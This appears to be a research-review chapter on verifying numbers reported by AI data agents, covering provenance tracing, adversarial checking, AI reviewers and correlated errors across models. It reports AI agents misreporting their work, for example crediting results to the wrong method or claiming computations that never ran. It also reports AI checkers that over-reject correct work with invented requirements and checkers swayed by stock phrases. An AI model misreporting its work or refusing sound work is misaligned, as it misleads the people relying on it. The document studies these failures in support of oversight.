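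A good score can still arise by chance when a file holds hundreds of similar numbers with similar labels. The program guards against this with decoys, which are wrong values close to the reported one. For 0.4583 it tries ten decoys from 0.4573 to 0.4593, always changing the last digit by an even amount. It pairs each decoy with the same words and scores it in the same way. The claim's rank among the decoys gives a p-value:

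*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / 11.

If the real value beats all ten decoys, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one decoy does as well, *p* rises to 2/11, or about 0.18.

The program then gives one of three verdicts. It certifies a claim if the score is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1, so the claim has to beat every decoy. It calls a claim untraced if no entry outside the bulk data has a matching value. Every other claim is unattributed, meaning the value exists but the program can't identify its source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed these strict thresholds before labelling any numbers, so they could not adjust the thresholds to fit the labels.

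In one example from the study, a paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best-matching entry, "half_chain_entropy_bits", had the value 0.87487, which rounds to 0.8749. It scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the program certified the claim. The human label for the claim was "traceable".

Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its methods. That value occurred 24 times in the files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best-scoring entry was a setting in a training configuration, and its score of 0.11 was just below the threshold. The program left the claim unattributed, and the human label was "wrong source". With a slightly lower threshold, the program would have attributed the result to that setting.

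Under these formulas, the program can also certify a figure from the wrong month, which matters for business data. Suppose an agent reports a conversion rate of 3.47% for Germany in May, when the files give 3.12% for May and 3.47% for June. The claim's words are "conversion", "rate", "Germany" and "May", and the June entry shares three of them. Its score is 3 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.67, well above the threshold. Unless another well-labelled entry equals one of the decoys, the program will certify the claim. It only considers entries with the reported value, so it never checks the entry for May. A checker who used the claim's words to find the German figure for May would notice the error immediately.

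The program also skips whole numbers, because most of those in a scientific paper are counts, indices or years. But in a business report, a whole number is often the main result, such as 4,200 paying customers. Anyone who adapted the method to company data would have to include whole numbers, and would probably have to rely more on the decoy test.

### How the tracing methods compare

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the program with a simple search for the value and with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model received the same labelling guide, text and three candidate entries as the human annotators, and it could not open any other files.

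Searching for the value anywhere in the files catches very few misattributed numbers. This check accepted 87% of the unsupported claims in one sample and 95% in the other. Across all 53 unsupported claims, the language model accepted 19 and the strict program accepted 7. All 19 of the model's mistakes were numbers from the wrong source, so the model most often missed the type of error the study was designed to detect.

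The fairest comparison uses the 129 claims that played no part in tuning any method. Of these, 94 were traceable and 35 were unsupported.

| Method | Claims accepted | Traceable claims accepted (of 94) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 33 |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 11 |
| Strict program | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Both model and program accept | 52 | 51 | 1 |

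Of the claims that the language model accepted, 89% were traceable, the same share as for the program. The model made more mistakes in total because it accepted many more claims. Requiring both to accept a claim worked best, since the model accepted all 51 claims that the program had correctly accepted and rejected 5 of the 6 that the program had wrongly accepted. These numbers are small, and the model depended on the program to find the candidate entries, but the result suggests that a model and a fixed rule make different mistakes.

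Most of the program's accuracy comes from comparing words. On all 211 labelled results, adding the word score raised the share of accepted claims that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoy test did not raise that share further, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried replacing the word score with a measure of similar meaning. With the threshold set for equal accuracy on the tuning data, that version certified only 21 of the 129 claims. Exact words matter because a mean and a standard deviation can have very similar labels.

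Because the program is cautious, it has low recall, meaning that it certifies a small share of the traceable claims. It certified 51 of the 94 in the table, but that sample contained an unusually large number of claims that it could certify. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated its recall at 34% on the submissions held back for the final test and 39% on the development test claims. It certified only 23% of all the results in the held-back papers.

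Most of the claims the program did not certify were traceable (19 of 31 in the held-back sample and 61 of 95 in the development sample). A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that a number is wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that the program had missed. In 13 cases, the program had found the right entry, but its score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence contained several numbers. In 6 cases, a neighbouring wrong value fitted equally well. In the other 18, an unrelated or vaguely labelled entry scored higher than the right one.

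Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem with the program that scored their agents. When they reviewed Claude Opus 5.5's rejected claims, they found 18 kinds of fault in the program, such as misreading a time period written in ordinary words. Fixing the faults raised the share of Claude's numbers that passed the binding check from 70.8% to 93.8%, though the answers had not changed. A team that builds its own tracing program should check a sample of the numbers it rejects by hand before blaming the maker.

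Checking only the most prominent numbers can also miss problems with the rest. The official judge in *Into the Unknown* applied only about 2.4 number-tracing criteria to each submission, and it rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as one of the two best agents. Yet the program certified 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% and 76% for those two agents. Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and been less careful with the others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of its numbers to test it.

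### Recording provenance during the analysis

The agents did not record where each number came from, so the tracing program has to guess. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, show that people also omit this information. They audited a materials laboratory's digital notebook, in which researchers attached measurement files and typed results alongside them. Of 26 typed values in six studies, 13 matched what the notebook's software read from an attached file, 4 differed, and 9 had no counterpart in the software's output.

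In one study, a researcher had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the software now read 8.97 from the file. The notebook could not show whether someone had changed the file, updated the software or selected a different part of the measurement. Penkov and Shen then redesigned the notebook to store each value with its source file, the name and version of the software that read it, and any selection the researcher made. It stores calculated values with their formula and inputs. A program can reread the stored files and flag any number that has changed.

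A data agent could store much the same information: the tables it used, when it read them, the full query and the version of the metric's definition. It should put these in fixed fields. The agents in Penkov and Shen's laboratory named the source files for their results, but only in free text, and left the results table empty. This made the sources hard to check with a program, though a person could still trace them.

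Some systems require the maker to link a number to its source. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a data-analysis agent that can state a basic numerical finding only by attaching the sentence to a value its code has computed. In their evaluation, the evidence the agent recorded supported 87.6% of the statements in its answers, compared with at most 78.5% for the other agents tested. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule enforces "provenance, not semantic truth". An agent could attach the words "average order value" to a median, and the link would still be valid. The error would, however, be in one identifiable place, where a checker could compare the description with the code.

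*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes checking each number when it is displayed. The AI model attaches each number to a structured record, and the software that displays the answer compares the two under a stated rule, such as an exact match or permitted rounding. Numbers are unverified by default, and the software marks one as verified only if the comparison succeeds. Because the display software does the checking, the model can't mark its own numbers as verified.

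### The reviewer in Claude Science

Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, has a built-in reviewer that applies the same idea to a whole analysis. Its launch announcement, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), describes an agent that flags incorrect citations, untraceable numbers and figures that do not match their code. The announcement does not report how many errors the reviewer catches or how often it raises false alarms.

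According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer rereads Claude's recent answers, the plan the user approved, the saved files and the execution record, which shows what code ran. It looks for statements that the record does not support. For example, it can flag a result that Claude reported as computed when nothing ran, a value that contradicts the file it came from, a step of the plan that Claude never completed, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the method.

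Comparing the work with the approved plan is valuable because an agent's own checklist may be incomplete. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but its launch program included only one of the sizes for those types. The agent then built a completion check from the launch program's list, and the check showed that all 41 runs on it had finished. Four planned runs were missing from that list, so the check could not detect their absence, but a comparison with the original plan could have.

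The reviewer runs automatically after answers and periodically during long tasks. It is on by default for Anthropic's Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers but not for Pro subscribers. Each finding appears with the statement in question, the evidence and a link to the relevant part of the session. Claude must correct the work or explain why the finding does not apply. Users can add their own checks but cannot remove or weaken the built-in ones.

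Anthropic says the reviewer does not rerun analyses or judge whether the method was right for the question. It also warns that the reviewer "reduces, but doesn't eliminate, errors" and tells users to verify results before relying on them. The $60 average order value would pass such a review because it matches the execution record, even though duplicate rows inflated it.

### When a traceable number comes from a bad analysis

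Tracing a number to its source doesn't guarantee that the analysis was sound. If an agent accidentally tests a prediction model on data also used to train it, the model will look more accurate than it is. The inflated accuracy will still be in the right results file under the right label, and it could pass every tracing check described above.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 96 research projects by AI agents, each with a report and the code behind it. When they ran the code, it reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in 8 of those it did not support what the report claimed about the work. Across all 96 projects, the most common faults were code that differed substantially from the described method (found 10 times) and leaks of test data or answers (7 times).

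One report attributed a fall in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to a particular technique, but the code used a different one. A checker who traced 0.1539 to its output file would have confirmed the number but missed the false explanation. Shen and colleagues' auditing system, which also compares the code with the written claims, detected 7 of the 8 projects that had such faults even though their numbers were reproduced. The system was not designed to judge whether an experiment was credible, and Shen and colleagues point out that a report can match its code and results in every detail and still rest on a flawed assumption or a badly designed experiment.

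## Starting from the assumption that the claim is false

A checker can recompute a number, trace it to the right file and still accept a bad assumption behind it, because neither step requires the checker to look for one. An adversarial check does, because the checker assumes the claim is false until the evidence supports it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, a position paper on scientific data analysis by AI agents, calls for such a "falsification-first standard". Agents can produce plausible analyses so easily that one more analysis supporting a claim is weak evidence, since nobody may have run the analyses that would have contradicted it.

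### What the checker does differently

Suppose a subscription company's data agent reports that the share of customers who cancelled fell from 5% in April to 3.3% in June. It counted 500 cancellations among 10,000 customers in April and 500 among 15,000 in June. A checker who recounts the same rows gets the same percentages, and the rows come from the right table.

A checker who presumes the claim false asks what could make the rate look lower if customers were leaving as often as before:

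- Filter. The June query might leave out some cancellations, such as those made by phone.
- Population. The June total might include people who have no subscription to cancel.
- Period. The system might record a cancellation only when the paid month ends, so that cancellations from late June appear in July.

The checker then queries the data for each possibility. In this case it finds that the maker used the wrong population. The company gave away 5,000 free trials in June, and the maker counted them as customers. Without them the rate is 500 / 10,000, or 5%, the same as in April.

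An ordinary review passes a number if the reviewer finds no fault. An adversarial check starts with the verdict "not shown" and passes the number only after the checker has tried specific ways to disprove it and recorded what each query returned. If the table did not distinguish trials from paid subscriptions, the verdict would stay "not shown", even though nobody had proved the number wrong. The checker should list its planned attempts before it starts, because otherwise it can always raise another doubt and no number will pass.

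The maker's explanation does not count as evidence. If the maker writes "free trials excluded", the checker treats that as another claim and counts the trial accounts in the maker's rows. AI models often fail to make this distinction. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on finding code smells, which are signs of poor software design. When the prompt asserted that the code had already passed an automatic analysis, both models accepted this, and for some kinds of smell they found no cases. Even empty phrases can sway a model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, single symbols or stock phrases that introduce a line of reasoning led Llama-3-70B to accept 81% of wrong answers on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, and the gap between them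 suggests that this weakness varies a great deal from model to model.

Telling a model only to "be critical" imposes none of these rules. The model may object more often, but it still has no list of things to look for and no standard of evidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how the wording of a prompt affects a model's ability to find known faults in written reasoning. With a general prompt, the model found 31% of omissions. With a prompt that listed the types of error, it found 79% and raised no more false alarms on sound reasoning. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it found 90%, but the share of sound reasoning it flagged rose from 20% to 50%, and it became worse at finding contradictions and invented facts. The experiment did not involve data analysis, but a model checking numbers would probably also do better with a list of ways the claim could be wrong than with a prompt to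 look for one suspected fault.

### How a checker inherits the maker's framing

The main argument for assuming a claim is false is that AI checkers often lean towards accepting what they check. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a standard set of mathematics problems. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a mistaken check were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

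Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how a checker comes to accept a wrong answer. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A model, as proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model, as critic, saw the answer and agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Elasky and colleagues compared these verdicts with hidden test results for the programming problems and with the true grid for the puzzles.

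Their published shares give the following error rates for the critics:

| Critic | Task | Wrong answers it endorsed | Right answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 27% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 37% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 53% | 4% |

An AI reviewer then labelled how four of the five critics had reached their verdicts. In 85% to 100% of the cases it reviewed where a critic endorsed a wrong answer, the critic had inherited the proposer's framing. The critic had adopted the proposer's rule, breakdown of the problem or expected result, and checked the answer against that instead of the original problem. When critics reached the right verdict, they had worked through the problem themselves in 95% to 100% of the reviewed cases. No human checked a sample of these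 labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is strong.

The judges made the same mistake. In one puzzle, the proposer explained its output as four copies of the input grid, two of them flipped. A judge who heard only the proposer compared row after row of the output with this description, found that they matched, and accepted the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the rule, but the judge never tried the rule on it. In the cancellation example, a checker that confirms that 500 divided by 15,000 is 3.3% makes a similar mistake, because it has accepted the maker's definition of a customer.

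Adding a critic helped the judge with three of the five models in the table (Gemini, Claude and the larger Qwen). The share of all answers that were wrong but accepted by the judge fell from 16–28% to 8–19%. The other two models showed no clear gain, and their judges did less of their own checking when there was a critic. In reviewed cases where the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had verified the answer itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. It summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. A checker's objection therefore needs evidence as much as the maker's explanation does.

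These critics did not start by assuming that the claim was false. For the programming problems, they were told to agree with any reasonable solution, and they lost if they disagreed with one that the judge accepted. The experiment shows how readily a checker who doesn't start from that assumption adopts the maker's framing, but it does not show whether the assumption would have prevented this. Blind recomputation avoids the problem more directly.

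### Correct work that checkers reject

Some checkers already reject too much. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers on 114 pairs of hardware designs, written in a language that describes how a circuit behaves. Each pair had one correct design and one buggy design for the same specification. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by AI models, and Mahmud confirmed every label by simulation. Each reviewer saw the specification and one design, could not run anything, and had to answer "correct" or "buggy" or abstain.

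| Reviewer | Buggy designs passed | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejections ranged from 2% to 59% of correct designs. Together, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. The worst results came mostly from older models, but GPT-5.4 still rejected more than a quarter of the correct designs. When a reviewer flags that much sound work, each flag is less informative.

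Mahmud read the rejections and found three recurring causes. Reviewers misapplied rules of the hardware language, such as those that set the width of a number. They invented requirements about timing, reset behaviour or coding style that the specification did not contain. They also rejected legal constructs from a newer version of the language. A checker of business data could easily make similar mistakes. It might object that an average counts empty cells as zeros, when SQL skips them, or that revenue should exclude gift cards, when the company's definition includes them.

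The prompt in *RTLReviewBench* was close to neutral. Models had to judge whether the design was consistent with the specification, and the only hint of suspicion was a warning that valid syntax does not prove correct behaviour. The paper therefore does not test the effect of assuming that a claim is false. But some models rejected a lot of correct work even without that assumption, and adding it could make them stricter still.

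A reviewer can also correctly reject work for a false reason. Mahmud had AI judges compare the reviewers' explanations with the real defects in all 1,309 cases where a reviewer had correctly flagged a buggy design. A person then checked every explanation the judges marked false. The explanations named the real defect in 94% of cases, but weak reviewers did much worse. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs and explained only 41% correctly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but their explanations cited valid syntax as the defect and didn't mention the reset. Following their advice would have left the bug in place. Similarly, if a checker rejects the 3.3% cancellation rate because of an imaginary rounding error, the maker can fix the rounding and report 3.3% again.

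Two studies bring this evidence somewhat closer to data analysis. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy versions of more than 700 short Python programs, and the models frequently rejected correct ones. Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, had models explain database queries and flag any faults. Individual models flagged between 0% and 47% of the correct queries, but these rates are rough because there were only 15 such queries.

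The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment mostly accepted too much, whereas Mahmud's reviewers mostly rejected too much. The critics were told to agree with reasonable work and saw a model's argument for its answer, while the reviewers saw only a specification and a design. The tasks and models also differed, so neither study can show which difference mattered. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a mathematics grader that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. A team can't assume that its checker needs to be more suspicious, so it has to test the checker on numbers it already knows to be right or wrong.

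The wrong numbers in such a test should be real mistakes from past work where possible. On 42 designs that had both a real bug and an artificial one, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. The answer key also needs checking. Mahmud removed six further pairs from the benchmark because their supposedly buggy designs failed only because of simulator quirks. Those six pairs had produced half of all the apparent misses.

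### Reasoning before the verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason afterwards. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it had to give a verdict before writing out any analysis. In 15 responses, the explanation reached the opposite conclusion from the verdict. One response called a design correct, worked through the logic and then concluded that the implementation was buggy.

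A revised prompt required models to give the reason before the verdict and to trace the circuit step by step. This raised accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points for three models that normally gave short answers, mainly by reducing false rejections. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. All 15 contradictory cases came out right. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length.

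Mahmud tested the two changes separately on the same three models to find out which mattered. Moving the reason before the verdict, without the tracing instruction, raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Tracing helped only when it came before the verdict. When the verdict still came first, adding the tracing instruction tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

This may explain why Jin and Chen found that asking reviewers for explanations made them reject more correct code, a result that otherwise looks contradictory. On one of their three collections of programs, asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict cut the number of buggy programs it passed from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. Their prompt asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o could only use the explanation to justify a verdict it had already given. But they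 did not test the opposite order, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

Mahmud asked each of three models for five answers per case and took the majority verdict, which left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 points. All five answers agreed in 93% to 94% of cases, including many where they were wrong. Combining answers from different models worked better than combining answers from one model.

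A data checker should therefore record its queries and their results before it writes a verdict. In the cancellation example, it should list the account types in the June total, calculate the rate for each type and only then decide whether the fall is real.

### Comparisons with a neutral prompt

Few experiments directly compare a prompt that presumes error with a neutral one, and none found so far does so for numbers from a database. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) told six models that a file of code contained a flaw. Most gave nearly the same verdicts as under a neutral prompt, where they already flagged almost every file, whether faulty or repaired.

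Elasky and colleagues instructed judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace the code themselves. They compared this sceptical version with a simpler one that left these instructions out. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give right and wrong answers equal weight. For a Qwen3.5-35B judge that saw only the proposer's answer, removing the sceptical instructions raised the score from 0.66 to 0.75. A larger Qwen judge's score hardly changed. A gpt-oss-20B judge's score fell from 0.79 to 0.72, perhaps partly because it produced more malformed answers without the longer instructions. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of suspicion, because the sceptical version included an instruction to favour "correct" when in doubt.

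Prompts designed to catch more errors can also reject correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes prompts tuned to find mistakes in proofs. They were good at finding mistakes but rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The researchers concluded that these prompts were too strict to use alone and searched for a combination that would also accept sound work.

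These results do not support a general instruction to assume that a claim is false. The instruction's effect varies between models, and where it helps a checker catch more errors, the checker may also reject more correct work. The assumption is easier to defend as a rule that both the maker's number and the checker's objections need supporting evidence.

### Requiring a counterexample that runs

The sceptical judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment already had to name a specific input on which a program failed before they could reject it. But they could not run the program, and they sometimes invented the failure. One judge overruled a correct proposer and a critic who agreed with it, claiming that the program overwrote the last item in a list. A line just above the supposed fault prevented this. The judge backed its claim with two traces of the same example, which contradicted each other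 and the program's real output. Critics made similar mistakes. One left a step out of its trace, then repeated the trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

Running the counterexample would have exposed both inventions. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to look for defects in the programs that grade the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*. An AI auditor read the grading programs for 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines of code, and reported possible faults. The researchers first confirmed that the code cited in each report existed. A second agent, the refuter, then saw only the report and the source code and tried to prove the report wrong. Any doubt counted as refutation. Where possible, the researchers turned the surviving reports into wrong or right solutions and ran the grading program on them.

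| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Written by the auditor | 723 |
| Cited code that exists | 715 |
| Survived the refuter | 158 |
| Tested by running a counterexample | 70 |
| Confirmed | 36 |

Of the other 34 reports tested, 2 were wrong. One test failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the benchmark's reference solution did not earn full marks in the researchers' set-up. Of the 38 tests with a clear result, 36 confirmed the report. The confirmed reports identified grading defects in 27 of the 82 tasks.

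The refuter removed many weak objections. Of the reports it rejected, 83% described intended behaviour or exaggerated a fault's importance, and only 4% contained invented numbers or misread code. A strict refuter reduces false alarms but risks discarding more real defects. The researchers ran tests only on the reports that this refuter let through, so nobody knows how many real defects it discarded.

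One confirmed type of fault, familiar from data analysis, is that totals can be right even when the data behind them are useless. A grading program for a data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to "unknown customer". Anyone could see the fault once this example had run.

For a reported number, the counterexample is a query that other people can run, together with the rows it returns. In the cancellation example, "the population may be wrong" is only a suspicion until the checker produces evidence, such as a query that lists 5,000 trial accounts in the June total and returns 5% when they are excluded. If the checker cannot produce such evidence, its objection is also "not shown".

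A query written by the checker can be wrong. In *VerifierBench* (2026), AI models wrote programs to test whether agents had completed their tasks. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections, depending on the model, came from programs that rejected every attempt, right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a similar bias toward rejection on one benchmark, where the grading programs their system wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

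A test on a case with a known answer catches a program that rejects everything. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution earned full marks before trusting a counterexample. A data checker can run its query on data from April, before the company offered any trials, and see whether it returns the established 5%. Jin and Chen propose a related safeguard for code. When a reviewer rejects a program, it must also supply a corrected version, and the system runs both through the same tests. If the original passes, the objection needs to be checked again.

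Some objections have no counterexample because they concern a definition, such as whether a person on a free trial counts as a customer. The checker can still show that the rate is 3.3% under one definition and 5% under the other, so whoever is responsible for the metric can see how the choice affects it.

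## How independent the checker is

A second result is more useful when it is less likely to be wrong in the same way as the first. A checker can demand evidence for every claim and still repeat the maker's mistake. For example, if both count free trials as customers, both will report a cancellation rate of 3.3%, and their agreement is no evidence that the trials belong in the count.

### Four kinds of independence

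A checker can differ from the maker in four respects, and each removes a different source of error.

| What differs | What this removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the checker starts a new session without the maker's conversation | The influence of the maker's reasoning and explanations | The same model can misread the question again |
| Model: a different AI model, or a person, does the check | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Different models share many mistakes |
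| Data or method: the checker uses another source or another way of calculating | Faults in the maker's extract, query or program | Both sides can use the same wrong definition |
| Stake: the checker gains nothing from either verdict | A motive to approve the number, or to object to it | An impartial checker can still be mistaken |

A checker can be independent in some ways and not others. An analyst whose bonus depends on the cancellation rate doesn't share the context or model of the AI that produced the figure, but has a stake in the result. Instructions can have a similar effect on AI agents, as in Elasky and colleagues' debates, where critics could lose by disagreeing.

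*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) uses a slightly different list for AI reviewers: a separate context, a single pass without memory of earlier reviews, no subordination to the maker, and a different model. In an earlier pilot that Song mentions, later reviewers could see earlier reviewers' conclusions and only confirmed them. The list omits a different data source, which matters more for numbers than for the documents and code Song studied.

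### How correlated errors weaken a check

Suppose the maker and the checker each get a number wrong with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability *p*². If they tend to fail on the same questions, both are wrong more often. The correlation *r* measures this tendency:

*r* = [P(both wrong) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

The top line is the excess of joint errors over what independence would give, and the bottom line is the largest value that this excess can take. So *r* is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two sides always fail together. Rearranging gives

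P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

Dividing by *p* gives the chance that the checker is wrong when the maker is: *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). If each side is wrong 5% of the time, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Both wrong | Checker wrong when the maker is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore makes joint errors more than ten times as common as independence would.

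Not all joint errors pass unnoticed. If the true rate is 5% and the two sides report 3.3% and 4.1%, the numbers differ and somebody can investigate. Only the cases where both reach the same wrong number, or two within the tolerance, get through. If *s* is the share of joint errors that match in this way, the rate of undetected errors is

*s* × [*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)].

With *r* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.6, about 1.6% of all numbers would be wrong and pass. This protection exists only if the checker produces its own number, as in blind recomputation, because a checker who only reads and approves the maker's work has no second number to compare.

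The AI's and the checker's errors can be correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose one question in ten is ambiguous, each misreads half of the ambiguous questions at random, and neither makes any other mistake. Each is then wrong on 5% of all questions, but both are wrong on a quarter of the ambiguous ones, or 2.5% of the total. The correlation between their errors is about 0.47. Clearer definitions would help more here than a different checker.

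In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a vote on the outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Double programming in drug trials applies the same idea with two versions and has the same weakness.

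### How often AI models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, most of them through their answers to multiple-choice questions on public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. On another, run by Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

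These percentages estimate *s*, the share of joint errors that match, but multiple-choice tests make matches more likely. A model must choose a listed answer, whereas a database query can return any number. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave models the same problems with and without answer options. Models that calculated a badly wrong value often chose the nearest option, so two models that calculated 41 and 44 could both choose 40.

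Two agents that query the same wrong table with the same filter will get the same wrong number, whereas two that make unrelated arithmetic slips will almost never get the same result. Anthropic's data team found that its agent's most common error was choosing the wrong table, column or definition, which is the kind that produces identical wrong numbers. We therefore can't assume that wrong numbers from a database rarely match.

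Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

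*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

For these three models, the result is about 1.4. It describes how much information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. With only two possible answers, two judges who are both wrong always agree, so the experiment measures *r* but provides no information about *s*.

Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on two sets of questions. The correlation was 0.46 across model families and 0.53 within them on one set, and 0.38 across families and 0.40 within them on the other.

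A weaker checker can have less correlated errors, but there is a price. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a small open-weight one (a model anyone can download), the correlation fell to 0.07. The small models were also wrong 34% of the time, compared with 11% for the leading ones. If the two sides have different error rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the formula becomes

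P(both wrong) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *r* × √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)].

With these averages, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of the questions, and a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8%. Using the small model as the checker would therefore catch slightly more errors, but it would also raise many false alarms, because it would contradict a correct leading model on about 29% of the questions.

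Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better sign of independence than which company made a model. They measured how often 38 models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, some of which required free numeric answers, and corrected for chance. They also compared how the models wrote on unrelated topics, using a file-compression program that can store two texts together in less space if they share patterns. The pairs of models whose patterns differed most had about half as much above-chance agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). Pairs whose texts differed more in meaning showed no such drop. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that choosing a checker this way would catch more errors. A team that has a set of numbers with known answers can measure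 shared errors directly.

Adding more checkers has limits too. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on the same 17. This was more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Some shared errors may come from faults in the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises this possibility about confident wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models in a small test.

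### When models do not repeat each other's errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's standard answer. On questions about science and general knowledge, these errors did not become rarer in larger models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, although inconsistent errors did. Asking the same model repeatedly cannot expose self-consistent errors, because it always gives the same answer.

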